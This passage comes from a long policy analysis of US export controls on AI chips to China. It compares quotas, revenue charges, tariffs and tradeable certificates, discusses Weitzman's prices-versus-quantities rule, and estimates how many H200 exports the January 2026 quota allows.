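| Smuggling costs halve | 25 | 45 | 33.3 | 36.7 |

When smuggling is possible, a quota guarantees only the legal quantity of chips, so the total, including smuggled chips, rises as smuggling gets cheaper. Under a charge, the total stays the same as long as some buyers still find it worth buying legally. If smuggling became much cheaper than in the table, legal sales would stop and the total would rise under the charge too.

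### Weitzman's rule

The standard way to choose between the two comes from Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*. A planner who knows everything can get the same result with either instrument. If the planner is unsure about costs and has to fix a price or a quantity in advance, the expected advantage of the price is roughly:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Weitzman had goods such as clean air in mind. For export limits, the "good" is chips withheld from foreign buyers. Its cost is the value of the trade that does not happen, and its benefit is the harm avoided. C″ measures how quickly the cost of withholding one more chip rises as the government withholds more. B″ measures how the benefit of withholding one more chip changes, and is normally negative because the first chips withheld prevent the most harm. σ² is the variance of the error in the planner's estimate of marginal cost.

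B″ + C″ determines the sign because it is the only part that can be negative. A charge is better if marginal cost changes faster than marginal benefit, and a quota is better if marginal benefit changes faster. This is because a charge lets the quantity vary, which is good when buyers' needs vary a lot but bad when a few extra chips could do a lot of damage.

Take the example without smuggling. C″ is then 1, because withholding another thousand chips raises their value to buyers by a thousand dollars each. Suppose that for every extra thousand chips abroad, the harm from the next chip rises by h thousand dollars. The formula becomes:

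Δ = σ²(1 − h) / 2

If demand is equally likely to be 20 above or 20 below the forecast, σ² is 400. On average, the charge is then better by $100 million when h = 0.5, and the quota is better by $400 million when h = 3.

Smuggling makes quotas more attractive relative to charges. With the smuggling costs in the example, the quota becomes better once h passes 0.75, instead of 1, because a leaky quota is less rigid than a perfect one and lets a few more chips through when buyers want them most. *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero, 1999) found the same tendency in a more general model. When the curves are uncertain and enforcement is incomplete, quantities gain an advantage over prices, and they are always better if the two slopes are equal.

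A bigger problem with applying the rule to a rival's chips is that Weitzman's planner counts everyone's gains, while a government that wants to limit Chinese compute is unlikely to count Chinese buyers' gains as a benefit. If the government counts only harm and the money that stays at home, the choice in the example depends only on harm, because the charge and the quota bring in the same amount of money on average. The number of chips varies more under the charge, so the quota is better whenever marginal harm rises with the number of chips, even slowly, and the charge is better only if marginal harm falls.

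Demand for chips and the harm each chip can do may also rise together. If researchers discover a much better way to use AI chips, foreign buyers will want more of them, and each chip will become more dangerous. A charge would then allow more exports just when each chip can do more harm. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation strengthens the case for a quantity limit, and I expect it to be common in AI.

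The rule matters less if the government can revise its policy quickly. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, study a government that updates its limits over time. If firms can save permits for later, today's permit price reflects the future policy they expect. In their basic model, this lets a government get the best possible result in every period with quantities, but not with prices.

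### How does harm grow with compute?

Nobody has measured this harm curve. Research on how AI performance depends on compute offers some clues, but a model's performance only partly determines the harm it can do.

The curve may flatten. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a standard scaling law in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls ever more slowly as training compute grows. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 90 times as much compute. They calculate that a developer whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year first pulls ahead of one with a fixed budget, but that the gap in loss later shrinks towards zero. If harm follows loss, each extra chip a rival gets eventually matters less than the earlier ones did, which would favour a charge.

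But their argument assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, or for contests that a small advantage can decide.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include the earlier paper's three authors, now conclude in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the result depends on how one measures performance. Any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, eventually converges for rich and poor developers. On many measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leader stays ahead. For example, a model that is right 99.9% of the time scores barely higher than one that is right 99% of the time, but makes a tenth as many mistakes.

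This does not settle the choice of instrument, because a lasting gap between developers can exist even if each extra chip adds less than the last. If performance rises by the same amount every time compute doubles, it has no upper limit, yet the millionth chip adds far less than the thousandth. Marginal harm rises only if harm grows faster than in proportion to compute. This can happen on the early part of an S-shaped curve, such as the one Fogelson and colleagues derive for accuracy on tasks with many steps. A quota would be better on that part of the curve, and a charge would be better further along.

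The case for a quota is strongest when harm jumps at a threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. If a rival needed a certain amount of compute to train a model that could break into a country's military networks, chips below that amount might do little harm, and the few that took the rival past it would do a great deal. A charge would be risky here because keeping the rival below the threshold would depend on an accurate forecast of demand.

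This argument has two problems. First, officials are unlikely to know where the threshold is. If it could be anywhere in a wide range, each extra chip adds a similar small risk of crossing it, so expected harm rises much more smoothly than actual harm would. Second, the threshold falls as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms make the same compute 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs would cross the threshold in a little over two years without getting another chip. To prevent this, a government would have to cut the rival's total compute by almost two-thirds every year. No limit on new exports can do that, so a quota would only delay the rival.

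My guess is that correlated shocks and possible thresholds make a quota the better choice against a military rival. A charge looks better for countries that the supplier does not regard as a threat, because extra chips there do little harm and the buyers' gains should count. Both judgments depend on guesses about how harm changes with the number of chips, which nobody can yet check.

### What trading adds

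Officials who set a quota must decide how to divide it. Suppose they give two exporters ten certificates each. The first exporter has another customer who would pay 80 for a chip, while the second is about to use its last certificate on a sale for 50. If chips cost 30, a certificate is worth 50 to the first exporter and 20 to the second. If the second sells its certificate to the first for 35, both gain 15. The chip goes to a customer who values it more, and total exports stay the same.

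Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved that a competitive market in suitably defined licences meets a pollution limit at the lowest possible total cost, whoever gets the licences at the start. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, point out that officials do not need to know any firm's costs to achieve this. Officials can also give licences to politically important firms without making the final allocation less efficient. For chips, the cost is the value lost by the buyers who go without.

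Tradeable certificates still control quantity rather than price, because they fix the total number of chips allowed. Trading only improves how buyers share that total, which is most useful when officials know little about who needs chips and do not mind who gets them.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradeable allowances to reduce the energy that AI uses and help smaller companies compete. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, so it does not matter for the climate aim who buys the allowances.

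A thousand chips in a weapons laboratory pose a much greater security risk than a thousand in a film studio. Pollution markets have a milder version of this problem, since smoke upwind of a city does more harm than smoke downwind. Krupnick and colleagues show that one-for-one trading generally doesn't give the cheapest solution in such cases, and propose exchange rates that reflect where the pollution goes. A chip regulator could similarly require a riskier buyer to hand in five certificates per chip. But unlike a power station, which stays where it is, a chip can be rented to someone else the next day.

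Even with correct exchange rates, fixed limits may work better than tradeable ones. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to tradeable limits, finds that this can happen when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefits of restricting each good are independent, tradeable limits are never the best instrument. The paper is about regulation in general, but the result would apply to two foreign laboratories that are each close to a dangerous threshold of their own. If one bought the other's allowance, it could cross its threshold. A separate fixed limit for each laboratory would prevent that.

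Tietenberg (2003) explains that in a competitive market certificates go to whoever values them most, which could be a state-backed laboratory looking for a military advantage. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analyse sales in which the harm to everyone else depends on who buys. If that harm is much larger than the object's value to any buyer, the seller does best to keep it and collect payments from those a sale would hurt. Their example is Ukraine, which gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons and received American aid. They model the sale of a single object, so the result does not carry over directly to millions of chips. But it explains why a government might ban sales to some buyers, however much they offer, and allow trading only among the rest. Officials would still have to check who the buyers are, as they do when reviewing licence applications.

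## What happened when the United States put quotas and charges on chip exports?

Since January 2025 the United States has tried a worldwide quota on AI chips, as well as two charges and a quota on sales to China. BIS never enforced the worldwide quota. The China quota probably allows at least 850,000 Nvidia H200s, but press reports account for only about 20,000 in mainland China and another 600,000 in storage in Hong Kong. There is much more evidence about how officials designed these instruments than about how buyers respond to them.

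### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they wanted. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, got a quota. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, the rule was meant to control where chips went, promote American products and give the US government leverage in deals with other governments.

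The quota was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts this at about 50,000 H100s. That is a quarter of one percent of the world's AI compute in May 2026. The same quota would have covered about 22,000 of the faster B200s. A government could raise its quota by up to 100% if it aligned its export controls with American ones, but the rule gave it no way to join the group of allies.

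Many chips did not count against the quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an exception for small orders and two kinds of approval for companies that met security standards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, approved companies had their own allocations, separate from those of the countries where they operated. One kind, universal approval, was open only to companies based in the United States or an allied country. It came with ceilings, which are listed in another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis.

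| Buyer in a capped country | Limit | Counts against the country quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer | About 1,700 H100s a year | No |
| Other buyer with a licence | Whatever remains of the country's 50,000 | Yes |
| Company with national approval | 320,000 advanced chips over two years | No |
| Company with universal approval | 7% of its worldwide compute in any one capped country, 25% outside the US and its allies | No |

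These exceptions could have let in far more chips than the quota itself. A cloud company with universal approval and 3 million H100s worldwide could have put 210,000 of them in one capped country, four times the country's quota. Ten buyers that each used the small-order exception in all three years would together have matched the quota. That exception was for universities, hospitals and similar buyers, but smugglers could have tried to use it through shell companies. So the quota limited who could own chips in a country more than the total number of chips there.

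The company ceilings were percentages, so they rose as the company grew, while the country quotas were fixed until the end of 2027. A company that had reached 7% in Brazil would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

Countries could not trade their quotas. If buyers in one country used only half of its 790 million TPP, a neighbour that had run out could not use the rest. Within a country, BIS subtracted each licence it approved from the total, so chips would presumably have gone to whoever applied first rather than to whoever valued them most.

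American allies and AI companies objected that the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), argued that the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

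The diplomatic objection seems the strongest. Switzerland had the same default quota as countries with far weaker export controls, and had no way to get the treatment the United States gave its closest allies. The argument about innovation is harder to assess, because most orders were small enough to qualify for the exception and large American cloud companies could still build abroad.

Announcing the end of the rule did not repeal it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. In the meantime, exporters were unsure what to do. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said in June 2025 that the best advice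 was to comply with the published rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Most of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026.

### The 15% revenue share

In April 2025, the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's slower H20 chip. Nvidia reported that this would cost it $5.5 billion, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a think tank that opposed the restriction. In August, the government let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips to China again in return for 15% of the revenue.

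If the seller passes on the full cost, a 15% share of revenue raises the price by 17.6%, because a seller that wants to keep $10,000 from a chip has to charge $11,765. If the share had applied to the $18 billion of H20s that Chinese companies bought before the restriction, the government would have received $2.7 billion.

The US Constitution bans taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS most of its powers, also forbids fees for licence applications. The government could argue that the share was not a tax because the companies agreed to pay it, and that a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China does not leave from any American state.

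The argument that the companies consented is weak, since they could not sell the chips without a licence. But neither had much reason to sue, because they might have lost the licences if they won. The share was also set by a deal with two companies rather than by a published rate, so a third chip designer could not have known what it would have to pay.

### The 25% levy

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the government got a quarter of the revenue. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* pointed out at the time that it was unclear how the government could legally charge this. In January it turned out that the government would tax the chips on their way into the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the steps:

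1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. The exporter brings them to the United States, because BIS requires an American laboratory to test each shipment before it goes to China.
3. The exporter pays a 25% import tariff, which Trump set by proclamation on 14 January 2026.
4. After the test, the exporter ships the chips to China under a licence.

The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, but the whole shipment has to pass through the United States. Sending the chips directly from Taiwan to China would avoid the tariff, but the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from countries other than the United States.

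The levy therefore looks like an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. A court could still decide that it is really an export tax. The detour through the United States might support that argument, because a chip that leaves from a laboratory in Texas is "exported from any State", while one sent directly from Taiwan to China is not. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. The 25% levy is also based on value. On a $30,000 chip it comes to $7,500, which is surely much more than the testing costs.

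In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also doubts that the levy is legal, because federal courts have been sceptical of new uses of tariff powers. It thinks Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue, because they benefit from the arrangement.

IAPS estimates that the 25% levy could raise at most $6.75 billion, based on sales of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. This is about 0.13% of annual federal tax revenue, but 35 times the 2025 budget of BIS. The actual amount could be lower, because customs officials charge the tariff on a chip's value when it enters the country. If an exporter imported an H200 at a declared value of $24,000 and then sold it for $30,000, the government would get $6,000, which is 20% of the sale price instead of the promised 25%.

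### The January 2026 quota

The rule that made H200 sales possible combines a quota with limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit matters because fast memory can make even a slow processor good at running models.

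The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This stops companies from designing new chips that fall just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Besides keeping exports to China and Macau within 50% of American shipments and not delaying American orders, the exporter has to make these promises:

- Exports will not take foundry capacity away from American customers.
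- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer will keep such users from renting them.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- A laboratory with no stake in the sale will confirm the specifications.

The exporter must also list the companies in China and seven other countries that will use the chips remotely.

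### How many chips does the quota allow?

BIS measures the quota in TPP, separately for each product, and counts from the product's launch to the date of the licence application:

quota for China = 0.5 × all TPP of that product shipped for use in the United States

The quota is therefore a running total with no annual reset. If Nvidia had shipped 1.7 million H200s to American customers since launch and 300,000 to China, it could ship another 550,000 to China.

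Outsiders have to estimate the American shipments. CNAS starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025 and assumes that 2 million of them were H200s. It also assumes that 85% of the H200s went to American customers, because the United States had about that share of the computing power outside China in early 2025. That gives 1.7 million H200s, half of which is 850,000. The MI325X adds around 40,000 H200-equivalents.

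Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gets a higher figure in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. He puts US sales of the H200 alone at about 2 million, which would allow 1 million exports. The H100 also meets both limits and is as fast as the H200, though its memory is slower. Nvidia probably sold another 2 million H100s in the United States, so counting them would double the quota.

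| Estimate | Chips that count | Quota for China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | H200 | 850,000 |
| CNAS | H200 and MI325X | 890,000 H200-equivalents |
| IAPS, based on CNAS | H200 and MI325X | 900,000 H200-equivalents |
| McGuire | H200 | 1 million |
| McGuire | H200 and H100 | 2 million |
| CNAS | All eligible chips | 2.3 million H200-equivalents |

The estimates vary mainly because of which chips they count. CNAS and IAPS expect the government to license only the H200 and the MI325X, because no other chips both qualify under the rule and face the tariff. If they are right, the lower estimates are better to use. But the rule does not exclude the H100, so the government could double the quota without changing the rule.

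The estimates also differ on how fast the quota will grow. CNAS expects little growth, because American customers have moved on to newer chips. IAPS expects growth of about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which would have added 450,000 by October 2026.

A quota that depends on domestic sales also gives the seller a reason to cut prices at home. Every two H200s sold to American customers create the right to export one more, so each domestic sale earns half an export right. In the previous section's hypothetical example, an export right was worth $33,300, so the seller could profitably discount each chip sold to Americans by up to about $16,700. This would not work for long with old chips that few Americans want, but it could matter if the government applied the same formula to newer ones.

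Even the lowest estimate, 850,000 H100-equivalents, would add more than 40% to the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. CNAS calculates that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. At that rate, using the full quota would add the equivalent of more than two years of domestic production.

### Would the conditions work?

McGuire argues that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully and address none of the security concerns if BIS applied it loosely. TSMC makes the H200 with the same production process and packaging lines as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive called advanced capacity "about three times short" of demand, and that SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026. With these shortages, almost any H200 made for China uses capacity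 or memory that an American customer is waiting for.

The rule lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account. If every customer waits a year for chips, an exporter could argue that a year is normal and that nobody has been delayed. Chips already in a warehouse would also not take any foundry capacity. But both readings make the promise to American customers weaker than it sounds.

IAPS thinks BIS cannot check the promises. An American company whose order is late might complain, but it would have to show that exports to China caused the delay. The foundry's order books contain the evidence about its capacity, but BIS does not normally see them, and the foundry has no reason to report a problem.

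The promises about use in China are even harder to enforce. An H200 has no remote off switch, and BIS can mainly threaten to refuse future licences, which matters little to a customer that has already bought all the chips it needs. The likely buyers also have ties to the Chinese state. McGuire notes that the US Department of Defense lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company", and CNAS cites research finding that nearly three-quarters of the firms that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies with no declared state ownership.

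These criticisms are convincing for the conditions on supply and use, but less so for the quota itself, because Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped and BIS can demand the records. CNAS objects that the government can change the quota at any time, which makes it more a statement of policy than a firm limit. McGuire worries that the same formula could be extended to Blackwell chips. It could then allow 2.5 million GB300s, and China would install more than ten times as much compute in 2027 as it would with Chinese chips alone.

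The administration's case is that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers on American technology while the United States stays ahead. Officials wanted to sell chips about 18 months behind the best, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that they also argued the earlier restrictions had let Chinese competitors gain ground. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that an American ban helped the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse.

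The point about older chips is only partly right. The H200 is slower than Nvidia's newer chips, but many of the largest AI supercomputers still use it, and a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The number of older chips the US government lets China buy therefore matters more than whether American chips lead by 18 months. The problem with ITIF's argument is that if Beijing prefers domestic chips, it can restrict imports itself after Washington lifts the ban.

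### How many chips has Nvidia shipped?

Almost no H200 chips had reached China by mid-2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this included Hong Kong.

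By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences allowed far more, up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

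By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. This figure comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), so it is less certain than the sales records BIS should have. If the figure and Kessler's statement are both right, nearly all of these chips arrived within four months.

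The best estimate for early December is therefore that about 20,000 H200s had been delivered in mainland China, or a few tens of thousands if other companies got theirs in the autumn, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so by this estimate exporters had used almost three-quarters of the 850,000 that CNAS calculated, even though Chinese developers had hardly any of the chips in their data centres. At $30,000 a chip, the tariff on the Hong Kong stock would be $4.5 billion.

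Nvidia does not seem to expect a quick change. Its forecast for the quarter after October 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Beijing's import policy has been the limit on legal supply so far, so the American quota and charge have not had a real test. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would buy at the taxed price if their government let them. The sales have not yet brought Nvidia much market share or done the damage that critics predicted. If Beijing approved imports of the chips held in Hong Kong, China's AI compute could rise by almost a third, as quickly as companies could install them.

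### Limits based on a compute ratio

The January rule caps China's purchases of a chip at half of American sales of that chip. If the government kept extending the rule to new chips, Chinese companies could buy half as many chips of each generation as American customers do. China would then approach half of American compute from imports alone, not counting the chips it makes or smuggles.

Some proposals would limit the total instead. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants the government to approve exports only while the United States has at least ten times as much AI data-centre compute as China. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1 so that some sales can continue. It would also allow only chips that are no better than the best ones China can make in large numbers. The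 H200 would not qualify today because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C.

Suppose the United States has A units of compute, China has C, and the required ratio is R to 1. If American compute does not change, the exports that the rule allows are:

X = A/R − C

If A = 100 and C = 10, a ratio of 10 to 1 allows no exports, 9 to 1 allows 1.1 units and 8 to 1 allows 2.5 units. At 8 to 1, American companies could increase China's compute by a quarter before they had to stop selling.

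A limit on the ratio of American to Chinese compute has two advantages over the quotas that the United States has tried. An ordinary quota limits only legal chips, but a ratio counts smuggled and Chinese-made chips as part of China's compute, so each one reduces the legal exports allowed by the same amount. The limit also adjusts as each country's compute grows. If American compute tripled to 300 while China's grew to 15 without imports, a 10 to 1 rule would allow exports of 15, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas would have stayed the same.

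The weakness is that somebody has to measure C. Because the allowance is the small difference between two large numbers, a modest error in C has a big effect:

| China's actual compute (US = 100) | Exports allowed at 10 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At 8 to 1, an official who believed China had 10 units when it had 12 would allow five times too many exports. The real uncertainty is larger. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

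Under Moolenaar's rule, the number of smuggled chips could by itself determine whether exports were legal. Suppose the United States has ten times the central estimate of China's compute. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 12 to 1 at the low end of smuggling to about 7 to 1 at the high end. The rule would allow exports at 12 to 1 but stop them well before the ratio fell to 7 to 1.

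Moolenaar proposes that American intelligence agencies estimate the ratio every year. AI Frontiers objects that these agencies have little experience with this kind of commercial data, and that one wrong number would affect a whole year of orders. The chips ordered that year would then stay in use for several more years. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before controls tightened in 2023.

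More frequent estimates would help, and a government could choose a cautious target. An error is more likely to mean a lost sale if the target is 10 to 1, and extra Chinese compute if it is 8 to 1. But better counting would not solve two problems. Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia, which a count of data centres in China would miss, and a Chinese government that wanted American chips would have a reason to hide how many it already had.

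### The draft of March 2026

The administration also considered a new worldwide system. BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was meant to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule with something simpler. The draft reportedly tied large exports to investment in the United States. Officials' only explanation for the withdrawal was that the discussions were preliminary.

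An investment condition works like a charge, except that the buyer owns the investment it pays for. Suppose a foreign company wants to buy 100,000 chips for $3 billion and has to invest the same amount in American data centres. The condition costs the company $60 million a year if that investment earns two percentage points a year less than it could get elsewhere, and nothing if the company wanted to build in the United States anyway.

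The condition would therefore discourage some buyers much more than others, for reasons unrelated to security. A rich state investment fund could meet it easily, while a cloud company in a poorer country might have no money left to invest after paying for its chips. Because the Treasury would collect nothing, the condition might avoid the ban on export taxes. But it would do little to limit a buyer with plenty of capital, and the American data centres that buyer paid for would compete with the buyer's own data centres for scarce chips.

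## How would tradeable certificates for chips or computing power work?

With tradeable certificates, the government would set the total amount of chips or computing power, as with a quota, but companies could buy and sell shares of it. Companies and countries cannot trade the quotas that the United States has put on AI chips.

Only one of the three main proposals for tradeable certificates would limit how many chips companies can build, and none is meant to keep chips from a particular country. A certificate scheme for exports would therefore need a new design.

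### An export scheme, step by step

Suppose the United States wants to limit chip exports to a group of countries that it neither fully trusts nor wants to cut off.

A certificate scheme first needs a unit. If each certificate covered one chip, a cap of 100,000 would allow 1.58 billion TPP of H200s but 3.6 billion TPP of B200s, so exporters would use their certificates on the fastest chips they could sell. Certificates for 1,000 TPP each would avoid this. An exporter would then need 15,800 certificates to ship 1,000 H200s and 36,000 to ship 1,000 B200s. TPP doesn't measure memory, so the government could add a separate limit on memory bandwidth, as BIS did in January 2026.

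Another possible unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. A chip running continuously uses 8,760 chip-hours a year. Chip-hours suit a limit on what data centres do, but they don't work for exports, because the seller cannot know how many hours a chip will run.

Suppose the cap is 1.58 billion TPP a year, equivalent to 100,000 H200s. The government would then issue 1.58 million certificates, which it could auction or give away. If the certificates for one H200 were worth $33,300, as in the earlier invented example, an auction would raise $3.3 billion a year. But American exporters could challenge the auction as a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

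Giving the certificates away weakens that challenge, but officials then need a formula for dividing them. Bornstein and Bedi describe the two that carbon markets mostly use. Grandfathering gives a company allowances for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. For chip exports, this would give most of the certificates to Nvidia and none to a designer that had never sold abroad. Benchmarking gives a company more allowances as its current output rises. An exporter could earn more certificates next year by shipping more chips this year, so it might sell some chips at a loss.

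Many governments give carbon permits away because companies might move abroad if they had to pay. This is a weaker reason to give away export certificates, because BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad. The risk of companies moving would matter more if data centres had to pay for certificates, because a company can build its next data centre in another country.

The certificates would exist only as entries in a registry, which would record how many each company has and every transfer between accounts. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter would surrender enough certificates to cover the shipment's total processing performance (TPP), and the registry would cancel them. Exporters that run short could buy more from those with some to spare. Officials would also have to decide whether to let banks and other traders hold certificates, which would make both trading and hoarding easier.

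The scheme's designers must also decide whether companies can save certificates for later years. Saving helps an exporter whose production is late, but it also allows a surge of exports in a single year. If exporters saved a fifth of their certificates each year for three years, they could ship 1.6 times the annual cap in the fourth. If the cap is meant to limit a military rival's access to chips, such a surge could defeat its purpose, so the certificates should probably expire quickly.

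Finally, the penalty has to be high enough that cheating costs more on average than buying certificates. If certificates for a chip cost $33,300 and officials catch a quarter of violations, the fine must be more than $133,000 per chip. If they catch a tenth, it must be more than $333,000. A shell company with no assets can't pay such a fine, so the government could require a deposit before each shipment or make the original seller liable.

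### Who should hand in the certificates?

Companies other than the exporter might also have to surrender certificates. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, a server company sells it to a cloud company in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer rents it. A government could require a certificate at any of these stages, and the choice would determine what the certificates limit.

| Who surrenders certificates | What the scheme limits | Whom officials must watch | What it misses |
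|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry or chip designer | New chips, including those for domestic buyers | A few foundries and designers | Existing chips and foundries outside the scheme, such as SMIC |
| Exporter | Legal exports | Designers, server makers and resellers | Smuggling and remote access |
| Owner | The stock of chips in participating countries | Every company with AI chips | Who rents the chips |
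| User | Calculations, or a type of calculation | Data centres and their customers | Unreported use and jobs split into small pieces |

Certificates for foundries would be the easiest to enforce, since TSMC makes most of the chips and knows how many. But they would apply equally to chips for American and Chinese buyers. To cut China's supply this way, the United States would have to reduce everyone's supply, with no guarantee that China would receive fewer chips.

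Certificates for users most directly target the harm a government might care about, such as a rival training a dangerous model. But they are by far the hardest to enforce, because officials would need to know what thousands of data centres are doing.

Export certificates fit the aim of current American policy best, because the limit applies only to foreigners and officials check each shipment once. But if a Malaysian company imports a chip and later moves it to China, nobody has to surrender another certificate unless the scheme covers re-exports. A government could close some of this gap by also keeping a register of chip owners, which would require some way to track chips after the sale.

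### Old chips and faster chips

An exporter surrenders a certificate only once for a chip that works for years. If the cap allows 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts five years, the stock abroad grows to 500,000 and then levels off. A government that wants to limit a country's total compute therefore has to account for how quickly chips are retired when it sets the export cap, or require certificates for owning chips.

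Ownership certificates would encourage companies to get rid of old chips. A company with a fixed number of certificates would have reason to use them on newer chips, which generally do the same work with less electricity. It could free up certificates by selling its old chips, and buyers outside the scheme might offer the best prices. The registry should therefore release an owner's certificates only after the owner proves that it has destroyed the chip or sold it to another participant.

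Faster and cheaper chips cause a different problem. The price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. In the earlier invented example, a chip cost 30 at home, the quota was 20, and the certificate was worth 33.3. After three years of falling prices, the same performance would cost 10.3 at home. If foreign demand and smugglers' other costs stayed the same:

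100 − (20 + s) = 10.3 + 2s, so s = 23.2

Smuggling would rise from 16.7 to 23.2. The certificate would be worth 46.5, or 82% of the foreign price, up from 53% at the start. Demand for compute would probably grow too, widening the gap further.

A fixed cap gets harder to enforce every year because the reward for smuggling grows. The government can raise the cap, which gives foreign buyers more compute, or keep it fixed and spend more on catching smugglers. Counting certificates in total processing performance (TPP) prevents faster chips from weakening the cap on legal exports, but it doesn't stop the reward for smuggling from growing.

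### Buyers who must not get chips

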